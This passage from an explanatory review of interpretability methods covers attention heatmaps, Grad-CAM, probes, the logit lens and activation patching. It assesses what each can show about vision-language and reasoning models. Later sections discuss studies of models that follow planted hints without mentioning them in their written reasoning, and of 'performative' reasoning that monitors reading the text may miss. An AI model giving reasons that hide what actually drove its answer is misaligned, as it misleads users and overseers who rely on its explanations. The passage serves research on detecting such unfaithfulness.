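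Liu and colleagues also changed the prompt. With highlighted images, they told the model to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. The reference answers are mostly text from the picture, so this instruction could raise the number of exact matches by itself. They also tested an instruction to focus on the relevant evidence without highlighting, and it changed the results by less than one point in either direction. But that instruction did not restrict the wording of the answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the highlighting. The highlighting probably contributed, since the score in a separate test fell by 5.1 points when they left out the smoothing. A cleaner test would keep the prompt fixed and compare the model's own map with a map from another model and with a randomly placed highlight.

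Probes and experiments that alter hidden states can test whether a model encodes the right answer while it gives a wrong one, and researchers have since applied these methods to image models.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

People also tend to trust an answer more when the attention map looks focused. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this trust is justified, using a set of measurements called the VLM Reliability Probe. The study examined three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and described the shape of each attention map with two numbers. The first, entropy, is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. The second is the number of separate regions of high attention beyond the first.

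Across 3,090 questions about the presence, number and position of objects, including some open-ended ones, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the count of extra regions and −0.012 with entropy, both indistinguishable from zero. On questions about the presence of objects, the two measures together also predicted correctness no better than chance in each of the three models separately. The separate results matter because pooling different questions and models could hide opposite trends that cancel out.

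In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention was concentrated in a single region, but it wrongly answered no. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, a second paper on the same project, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that earlier research had shown that attention can mislead.

These results are compatible with *Seeing but Not Believing* because they concern a different property. Mann's group measured how concentrated the attention was, while Liu's group measured whether it fell on the evidence. A map that focuses sharply on the wrong object counts as perfectly focused in the first study and as a failure in the second. Attention does carry some information about correctness. A classifier given the attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 predicted correctness with a score of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but a person looking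 at an averaged map can't see whatever the classifier picked up.

Mann and colleagues also masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and by 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary even though its shape does not predict whether the answer will be right. The drops show that these patches contained something the models needed. To show that these patches mattered more than others, one would compare the drops with those from masking the same number of random patches, since hiding almost a third of any picture may remove something relevant.

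### Attention to objects that are not there

If the amount of attention revealed whether a model relies on the image, the model should attend to the image less when it names an object that isn't there. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reported this pattern in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, where words for real objects came with significantly more attention to the image than words for invented ones.

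Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no such difference in later layers. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and sorted the objects it mentioned into real and invented ones. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image peaks, both kinds received about the same amount of attention. The supplement reports the same result for three more models.

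The different layers might explain the disagreement, but *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) identifies a problem with the earlier result itself. Attention to the image declines as a description gets longer, and models tend to invent objects toward the end. Suppose real objects get an attention of 0.30 and invented ones 0.32 early in a description, and 0.10 and 0.12 late in it. Invented objects get more attention at both points. But if 80% of the real objects and only 20% of the invented ones come early, the overall averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones, so real objects appear to get more attention.

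Zohrabi and colleagues observed a reversal of this kind in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 5,000 samples. At most positions in the text, invented objects got as much attention as real ones or more. Repetition also distorts the comparison, because models attend more to the image when they first mention an object and are more likely to repeat real objects than invented ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and invented objects largely disappeared. Zohrabi and colleagues still use attention in their own detector, which takes the weights of individual heads and layers along with the model's confidence and the position of the word.

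Wang and colleagues then examined what information the model had extracted from the regions it attended to. They used the logit lens, which feeds a hidden state from a middle layer through the model's output layer to see which word it makes most likely. When the model mentioned a suitcase that was in the image, the regions with the most attention yielded fragments such as "suit" and "lug." When it invented a cell phone, the most-attended region was a blurry patch on the ground, and it yielded no word for a phone. A detector based on this comparison caught about 80% of the invented objects, and about 79% of the objects it flagged were invented. The contents of a region were thus more informative than the amount of attention, but they were still misleading in many cases.

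To test whether those regions had caused the invented objects, Wang and colleagues masked them and had the model describe the image again. In about two thirds of cases, the invented object disappeared. In the rest, it stayed and the attention moved elsewhere. For example, the model mentioned a microwave in a kitchen without one while attending to a region that the logit lens decoded as "vent." They attribute such cases to associations like the one between kitchens and microwaves, and suggest that the model attends to some region before naming any object, almost as a routine.

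The microwave example most clearly shows the risk of using a map as an explanation. A heatmap would suggest that the model wrote "microwave" because of the vent, but the model still writes the word when the vent is masked. The other two thirds are harder to interpret. Once one word in a new description changes, the rest can change too, so an object may disappear even if the masked region had nothing to do with it. As with planted hints, one would need a baseline, here the rate at which invented objects disappear when one masks regions that received little attention.

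### Gradient and class-activation heatmaps

Gradient heatmaps start from the output and work backward. For every pixel, they show how fast the score of an answer would change if one changed that pixel slightly:

importance of pixel i = |∂(score of the answer) / ∂(pixel i)|

Unlike an attention weight, this number takes every layer into account, but it measures only the effect of small changes to the actual input. Suppose the score is the sum of two signals but can't exceed 1, and both signals equal 1. A small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Removing one signal has no effect either, but removing both drops the score to zero. The same problem arises with Serrano and Smith's documents that contain several telling sentences.

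Class-activation maps work at the level of features. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes a late layer of an image network, in which each channel responds to some visual feature at each position:

weight of channel k = average over all positions of ∂(score) / ∂(response of channel k at that position)

heat at a position = sum over k of (weight of channel k × response of channel k there), or 0 if the sum is negative

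Suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1 for the answer "yellow." On the peel, they respond with 3 and 1, which gives a heat of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. On the table beside it, they respond with 0 and 4, which gives −4, so the map shows 0. The map highlights the peel, but it would look the same whether the first channel responds to yellow surfaces or to curved, banana-like shapes. The map therefore can't settle whether the model ignored the color it detected.

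Agreement between such maps and human judgment can't settle the matter. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a method based on Grad-CAM ranked patches inside the marked region above patches outside it 68% to 81% of the time, compared with 79% to 85% for their selected attention layers. These figures measure how well a map finds the region that people consider relevant. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because a model that answers from a faulty cue should produce a map that looks wrong to people.

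Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that do not depend on human judgment. In the first, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that reflects what the network learned should change as this happens. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct ones. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back toward the image, produced nearly the same maps even after the higher layers had been randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the network, and they look convincing because people find the outlines of objects meaningful.

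Passing shows only that a method's maps depend on the network. Conversely, a map can change while the prediction stays the same, as the X-Shift study demonstrated in 2026. This resembles the case of the networks that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide their use of pronouns, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too. If the intervention also altered how the network reaches its prediction, the new map might be correct, but someone who sees only the map and the prediction can't tell whether this happened.

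Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by changing the image. Xiong and colleagues (2026) use image editing to evaluate explanations of chest X-rays. An edit that changes a single feature serves the same purpose as a planted hint. For example, researchers could recolor the banana's peel from blue to red without changing its shape. If the model still answers "yellow" with the same probability, the color change didn't affect the answer, even if the heatmap strongly highlights the peel. The model may still have encoded both colors correctly, and researchers have to decode its hidden states to find out.

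## Probes: what can be decoded from hidden states

To find out what a hidden state encodes, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers in that state. If a probe reliably detects the blue peel while the model answers "yellow," that result supports claim 1, that the information was encoded. A probe alone can't support the other four claims, and even claim 1 requires careful comparisons.

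### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the color of a banana. She runs the model on many pictures of blue and yellow bananas and saves the hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the question. A linear probe turns each saved state into a probability:

P(blue) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5, then w · h + b = 1 and the probability of blue is 73%. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries. The researcher adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the known colors as closely as possible, without changing the model. Then she tests the probe on pictures not used in training. If half of them show blue bananas, a probe that can't distinguish the colors should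 be right about 50% of the time.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used such probes to test whether language models encode a rhyme before they write it. They had models complete couplets and trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens earlier. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at the next position when tested on 200 other couplets.

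### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Wang and colleagues used on invented objects, requires no training, because it reuses the model's own output layer:

scores for all tokens = output matrix × rescaled hidden state

The logit lens applies a model's output layer directly to the hidden state of a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. In the blue banana example, "blue" might score highest in a middle layer and "yellow" in the last. The lens can't have learned the right answers from labels, but it detects only information that the output layer can already turn into a word.

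It often fails to find any. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, the top result in more than half of the layers was often just the token that the model had read at that position. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer:

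tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A × h + b)

They chose the matrix A and vector b so that the result matched the model's final output as closely as possible. This "tuned lens" produced sensible predictions in layers where the logit lens had failed. Because the tuned lens is trained on the model's own output, it has less opportunity than an ordinary probe to learn the correct answers by itself.

### Why a probe may succeed

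*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued many properties they could decode from hidden states. Critics then asked what these successes meant.

One worry was that a probe may learn the task from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with ELMo, an early language model. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they created a control task in which each word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined:

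selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about equally well on the real task, but the large network's 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%, because the large network could also learn almost any tags it was given.

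Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorized the real labels, but not that it did. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite.

A model can also encode properties that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences 82.8% of the time in one such network, where guessing would score 50%. After training on the same amount of ordinary data, the figure was 82.9%. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When they started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell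 to between 61% and 64%, but was about the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

They then built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. In half of the strings, they inserted a "c" at a random place where it was irrelevant to the decision. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance.

These networks were small and had a single task. A large language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so it's hard to name a property that is never useful for prediction. The model may encode the tense of a question because tense helps it predict some later word, even if tense has no effect on whether it answers A or B.

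Anything in the prompt, such as the professor's opinion, is even easier to decode. A probe can also derive things from the prompt that the model never worked out. If a hidden state contains the numbers 3 and 4 as separate entries, a linear readout that gives each a weight of 1 yields 7, whether or not the model added them. It is useful to compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the words of the prompt. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes this control, along with shuffled labels and randomly compressed hidden states, but says these controls don't rule out every correlation with the wording.

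Finally, a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property it is meant to detect. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of a probe for a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant's service. If people who liked the service usually liked the food too, the probe may detect their opinion of the food instead. Testing it on more reviews of the same kind won't reveal the mistake, because the correlation holds there too. Similarly, a color probe trained on ordinary photographs could learn to detect bananas instead of yellow. Researchers can prevent this by training the probe on pictures in which object and color vary independently, or expose it by changing one attribute at a time.

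Belinkov (2021) surveys these criticisms in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model, so a figure such as 87.8% means little without upper and lower bounds for comparison. Belinkov considers absolute claims about the quality of a model's representations hard to defend, but accepts relative claims about how easily one can extract a property. To learn whether a model uses the property, researchers have to intervene in its hidden states. This is still the accepted view, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite it as one reason to build readable concepts into a model during training instead of searching for them afterward.

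### What controls can and can't repair

A control can make claim 1 convincing if it tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to use. For parts of speech, that shortcut was the word's identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), it was a hidden state's position in the text, because states from earlier positions more often had the property the probes were meant to detect. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still outperformed the control probes, so they had detected more than position.

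No control of this kind can show that the model uses the information. Two models could be identical up to layer 10, with the professor's opinion affecting the later layers in only one of them. A probe at layer 10 would receive the same hidden states from both models, so it would have to score the same.

Ma and Rui found this when they followed up on their rhyme probes. They took the hidden state at the line break from a run with a different rhyme and copied it into the original run. In Gemma-3-27B, this led the model to use the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the state almost never changed the rhyme, although the probes had found the rhyme at the line break in those models too. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

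A probe's accuracy doesn't identify a single direction to intervene on. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two methods of finding directions that distinguish three kinds of failure in a medical model. Their accuracies were nearly the same, at 51.2% and 51.5%, but they found different directions.

### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

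In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) compare a probe's accuracy with that of the model's answers. They tested nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 80 questions from CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about causes. The prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer.

Each question is paired with one that swaps cause and effect but is otherwise alike, so a probe that detected only the topic would give the same result for both. Ding and Zhang trained their probe on stories that agree with common sense, then applied it unchanged to the 80 questions. If the probe had learned to recognize what is plausible in the real world, it would fail on these questions.

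They also used several controls. The sham control repeats the procedure on stories about made-up things, for which there is no common-sense answer. The random-direction control replaces the direction found in the hidden states with random ones. A third control, following Hewitt and Liang, gives each pair of cause and effect a random label.

| Measurement | Accuracy across the nine models |
|---|---|
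| Probe, best layer | 96.9–100% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 63.9–69.2% |
| Random directions | 54.8–65.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 50.0–58.3% |
| The model's own yes or no | 35.0–52.5% |

The probe was about 50 percentage points more accurate than the models' answers. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the story supports but rely on common sense when they reply.

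The second half of this conclusion doesn't fit the numbers well. A model that always followed common sense would get all of these questions wrong, not half of them. Two of the nine models answered yes to every question, which is correct 47.5% of the time.

The random-label control is also weaker than it looks. Only 13 of the 31 cause-and-effect pairs appeared in both the training and the test questions. A probe that memorized every training pair would label those 13 correctly and guess about half of the rest correctly, scoring roughly 71% overall if all pairs were equally common. The control probes came close to this limit, so the gap of 30 points or more between them and the real probe doesn't show that the probe was bad at memorizing.

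A more serious problem, which Ding and Zhang concede, is that the probe's labels partly coincided with the format of the question. A probe could have scored well by detecting only whether a question was in its original or reversed form. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe already reached 98.8% on the commonsense questions at layer 4, which suggests a simple cue. Ding and Zhang therefore rely more on stricter questions that distinguish a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model were both right on all of these, so the best evidence that the probe tracks causes comes from questions where there was no gap between the two.

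Besides the probe results, Ding and Zhang report that Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct direction 98.8% of the time when it had to pick between two arrows instead of answering yes or no. This suggests that the model can use the direction in at least one format, although the correct arrow was always option A in the version whose options they describe.

Changing the hidden states gave mixed results. On commonsense questions, removing the direction that separates the paired questions from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the difference between the model's outputs for them by 96%, compared with 32% for the sham direction and no reduction for a random one. Pushing the state along the same direction barely changed the model's accuracy on the 80 questions. Ding and Zhang also replaced the whole hidden state with one from a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly, which corrected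 24 of 42 wrong answers. But they made this change in the last layer, so the model simply gave the other question's answer.

The gap itself supports only claim 1, and only if the probe detected the answer rather than the format. It doesn't support the other four because, as with the one-word answer "yellow", the models didn't act on the information and offered no explanation. Ding and Zhang define "encode" narrowly, but their remark that "the hidden state knows, the answer does not say so" goes further than their measurements.

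### When a probe fails

When a probe fails to decode a property, this shows only that one kind of probe, trained on a particular set of examples, didn't find it at one layer and position. Belinkov quotes researchers who mistakenly treated low accuracy as a sign that a model doesn't represent a property. A failure is more informative if the same kind of probe can decode, at the same layer and position, another property that the researchers know is present.

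A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. Suppose two entries of a hidden state can each be 1 or −1, and the property is present when they are equal. The two entries fully determine the property, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. Hewitt and Liang may have found a real case when they decoded which word in a sentence depends on which. A small neural network scored 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. They concluded that the simpler probe couldn't extract some of the information about sentence structure. However, the network also scored 93.0% on the control task, so memorization may explain part of its advantage.

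The information may also be at a position the probe didn't test. Ma and Rui's probes did much worse at the positions after the line break, where the models were writing the second line. A researcher who probed only those positions might have concluded that the models had lost the information about the rhyme, when most of them were still getting it from the last word of the first line.

A probe that works well on one set of questions can fail on another. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six stricter question types out of the probe's training, it got only 2 of 24 questions of one type right, although the model answered all 24 correctly.

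## Probes on written reasoning: answers settled early

Researchers have also trained probes on models that write out their reasoning. If a probe can predict the final answer before the model writes anything, the reasoning looks like a justification for a choice already made. Two papers from March 2026 report such results, one with planted hints and one without. These results are good evidence that models often settle on an answer early, but a model can do that and still give its real reasons.

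### Predicting whether a hint will change the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect what they call motivated reasoning. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), CommonsenseQA and AQuA (algebra). Each model answered every question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint toward that option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct, or an earlier reply attributed to the model itself.

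Suppose a model answers A without a hint. The label of a later response depends only on the hint and the new answer:

| Hint favors | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | motivated |
| B | A | resistant |
| A | A | aligned |

These outcomes cover nearly all responses. Models rarely switched to an option the hint did not favor, which suggests that the hint's content, and not just the extra text, caused most switches. The earlier reply changed answers most often and the tag least often. Models resisted hints most on algebra and followed them most on common sense.

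Mirtaheri and Belkin wanted only chains of thought that don't mention the hint, so they discarded any that contained the words "hint," "expert" or "metadata." They did not filter responses to the earlier-reply hint, so some of those may mention it. Their probe is a nonlinear model called a recursive feature machine. It scores a hidden state by its similarity to the training examples and repeatedly adjusts the measure of similarity to emphasize the directions that matter most for its predictions.

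The probes first had to identify which option the hint had favored. At the end of the reasoning, they were right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. Their accuracy was lower for Llama but well above chance. In one example (Qwen on MMLU with the expert's opinion, at layer 20), accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to nearly 25% in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

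They then trained probes to detect motivated cases and scored them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of the other kind, where chance is 0.5. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82.

For comparison, GPT-5-nano read the full prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The test covered only motivated and aligned cases, since the answer alone is enough to recognize a resistant case. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano, and probes applied at the end did better, though only slightly for Llama. In one case, a tag changed Qwen's answer to a science question from A to B. GPT-5-nano judged that the hint had not motivated the answer, while the probe scored the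 case 0.954.

### What the probe may have detected

The labels come entirely from behavior. A "motivated" label means the hint changed the answer (claim 2), so a probe trained to predict that label can't establish claim 3. Recovering the hinted option supports only claim 1, since the hint stayed decodable even when the model didn't follow it.

A probe could also distinguish motivated from aligned cases without detecting any act of rationalizing. The model gives the hinted answer in both, and the cases differ only in whether it would have given that answer without the hint. If the hidden state encodes both the hinted option and the model's own preferred option, the probe can compare the two and classify the case as motivated when they differ. This comparison would work just as well in a model that never wrote an explanation.

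A probe might score well by detecting how hard a question is, without using the hint. Suppose a model follows every hint on 50 hard questions and ignores every hint on 50 easy ones, and each question has four options. The hard questions produce 150 motivated and 50 aligned cases, and the easy ones produce 150 resistant and 50 aligned cases. A probe that detects only difficulty gives the higher score to every motivated case and to half of the aligned ones. Its AUC is 0.75 for motivated against aligned cases, and 0.90 for motivated cases against all others. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but the example shows that an AUC of 0.8 could come from difficulty alone.

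Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, ran a similar experiment to measure how much such shortcuts contribute. They collected responses in which a model solved a math problem it had got wrong without a hint toward the correct answer, but never mentioned the hint in its reasoning. They then trained classifiers to distinguish these responses from ordinary correct solutions.

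| What the classifier received | AUC, Llama-3.1-8B | AUC, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Hidden state for the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Text, through a small language model | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The hidden state at the end improved on the best simpler method by 0.08 to 0.11, so it carried some extra information, but the question or the text accounted for much of the signal. The text classifier is a fairer comparison for a probe than GPT-5-nano was, because Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes learned from thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5-nano received only instructions.

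Angdembay and colleagues also applied their hint probes, which were trained on math problems, to the chains of thought that experts had labeled for *FaithCoT-Bench*. In Llama, the probes detected unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers slightly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.616 across layers. A probe trained on the question alone did not beat chance, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. The hint probes did no better than chance on Llama's correct answers or on any of Qwen's answers. Probes trained on models instructed to justify a given answer also failed to detect the cases experts had labeled unfaithful, although they easily recognized new examples of instructed justification. A probe that detects instructed rationalization may therefore miss the unfaithful reasoning that experts recognize.

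Angdembay and colleagues observed that the answer changed and the text didn't mention the hint. They treat as a separate inference the claim that the model began with the answer and wrote the reasoning to fit. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features play any causal role.

### Answers that are decodable from the start

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used no hints. They cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

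- An attention probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions so far, using weights it has learned, and predicts one of the four options.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning early and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and names the option the model seems to favor. Its instructions tell it not to solve the question itself and to name no option if the text gives no clear sign.

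On MMLU, the attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. The same kind of probe scored 28%, about chance, when trained on random labels. A linear probe that read a single position scored only 32%. This suggests an ordinary explanation for the mid-reasoning dip that Mirtaheri and Belkin saw. The first and last positions have the same role in every response, while a middle position can fall on any word, and the hint may be easy to decode from some words but not others.

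On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, which is harder, all three started out much less accurate and improved together. Boppana and colleagues calculated the average difference between the rates at which probe and monitor accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning "performative" when the model is internally confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

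One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. Another question was about what a print command does in Python 3. At first, the probe gave the highest probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

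DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realization in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. Such remarks are therefore more common when the model is uncertain. However, Boppana and colleagues found that neither the remarks nor the shifts in the probe's prediction consistently came first, so a particular "Wait" may not mark a change of mind.

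Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the reasoning early. When DeepSeek-R1 stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. They also report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. On average, then, these models write a lot of text that they don't need to get the answer right.

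The gap between probe and monitor is weaker evidence of concealment, because the monitor has nothing to read before the reasoning begins and is instructed to withhold judgment until the text shows a preference. A teacher who knows the answer but explains the facts before stating it would produce the same gap.

### Whether a decodable answer is a settled one

A probe can succeed even if the model hasn't decided anything. When a model is about to write "B," its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that letter, whether B is its conclusion or an option it is about to reject. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these cases by training one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another to predict the final answer. They applied both probes to Qwen3.5-4B on artificial logic puzzles, just before the model first named a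 wrong candidate.

The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, and the second only 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. Accuracy in decoding the final answer rose from 18% sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion to 86% one token before. On these puzzles, a successful answer probe would mostly have been predicting the next few words.

The result did not hold on MMLU. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B there with an attention probe like the one Boppana's group used, at positions where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own by 23. The final answer was also decodable before the model had mentioned any option. The model, the task and the probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. Still, the MMLU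 result makes it unlikely that the early answers decoded in *Reasoning Theater* only reflected words the model was about to write.

Even then, the model might not yet prefer the answer that a probe can decode. Forced answering tests this by asking the model for its answer directly during the reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), these answers changed substantially during the reasoning and usually became stably correct only near the end. On MMLU, however, forced answering agreed with the probe for the two large models, so the evidence of early commitment on those questions is good.

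### Early commitment and honest reasons

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and recalls Canberra as soon as it reads the question. It then writes that Sydney is larger but Canberra is the seat of government. The text didn't produce the answer, because the model had already settled on it. But the text may report the knowledge that did produce the answer, in which case the text isn't a rationalization.

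An explanation can also omit a cause of an answer that forms gradually, as in the "nudged reasoning" that Macar's group described. Timing therefore can't establish claim 3. It can show that certain sentences came too late to cause the answer, but the reasons in those sentences may have influenced the answer before the model wrote them down. Boppana and colleagues say that their account explains less about after-the-fact rationalization of the kind Turpin's group found. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) tracks how the predicted answer changes during the reasoning, which bears only on the first claim in its title, that models decide early.

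A model may also check an answer it has already settled on. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied this in three models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut off each chain of thought after every sentence and forced the model to answer. They excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. This boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma 4 and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Before it, models often held a different answer with some confidence and later revised it. After it, models still expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but the answer almost never changed.

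Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, and in 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. The comparison is not quite even, because in the second condition the researchers also removed everything after the boundary. That left the model with only the altered derivation, while in the first condition it could still read an intact one.

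They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But a genuine check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged. To test whether the checks work, one could plant an error before the boundary, let the model continue, and count how often it catches the error.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when each of nine models had settled on the correct answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed at 61.9% of steps. Most of the mismatches were what they call "confabulated steps," in which the model keeps writing while the probability of the answer barely changes. In 314 responses with such steps, the answer never changed during one, but the definition almost guarantees this.

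In a second, more informative test, replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more, so the answers did not depend on what those steps contained. But Li and colleagues use "confabulated" only to describe timing, and an unnecessary step may still give a true reason.

### Answers that form as the model writes

In some tasks, the model has no answer to justify when it starts writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to write out the steps: first B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. For every layer and token position, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict each variable's value. They trained on 10,000 problems and tested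 on 2,000, and no calculation appeared in both sets.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the reasoning predicted the final answer 18% of the time. Most of the other models had almost exactly the same figure, so it probably reflects guessing the most common digit. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 97%. Probes could decode the intermediate value B about half the time before the reasoning began, and always during it. When a problem included a variable the answer did not require, probes found its value at most 44% of the time, which suggests that the model computed mainly what it needed.

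Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching, because a probe can fail even when the answer is present. They copied hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another. The final answer often changed to the first problem's answer when they replaced states in the written steps, but rarely changed when they replaced states in the problem statement. Together, the probing and patching results are strong evidence that these models computed the answer from the steps they wrote, rather than inventing the steps to fit an answer they already had.

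This fits the difference that Boppana's group found between recall and harder reasoning. However, Kudo and colleagues kept the written steps fixed while they patched, and they say they did not study what caused the model to write those steps. Their test would therefore not reveal nudged reasoning.

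## Editing hidden states: how causal tests work and mislead

Kudo and colleagues changed hidden states and saw the answer change too, which let them conclude more than a probe would allow. Such edits can test claim 2, that a piece of information drove the answer, and claim 3, that the stated reasons did not. Editing hidden states while the model writes its explanation can also test whether the explanation draws on the real cause. But the methods differ in what a positive result shows, and an edit can produce the predicted answer through a process that the unedited model never uses.

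### Removing information

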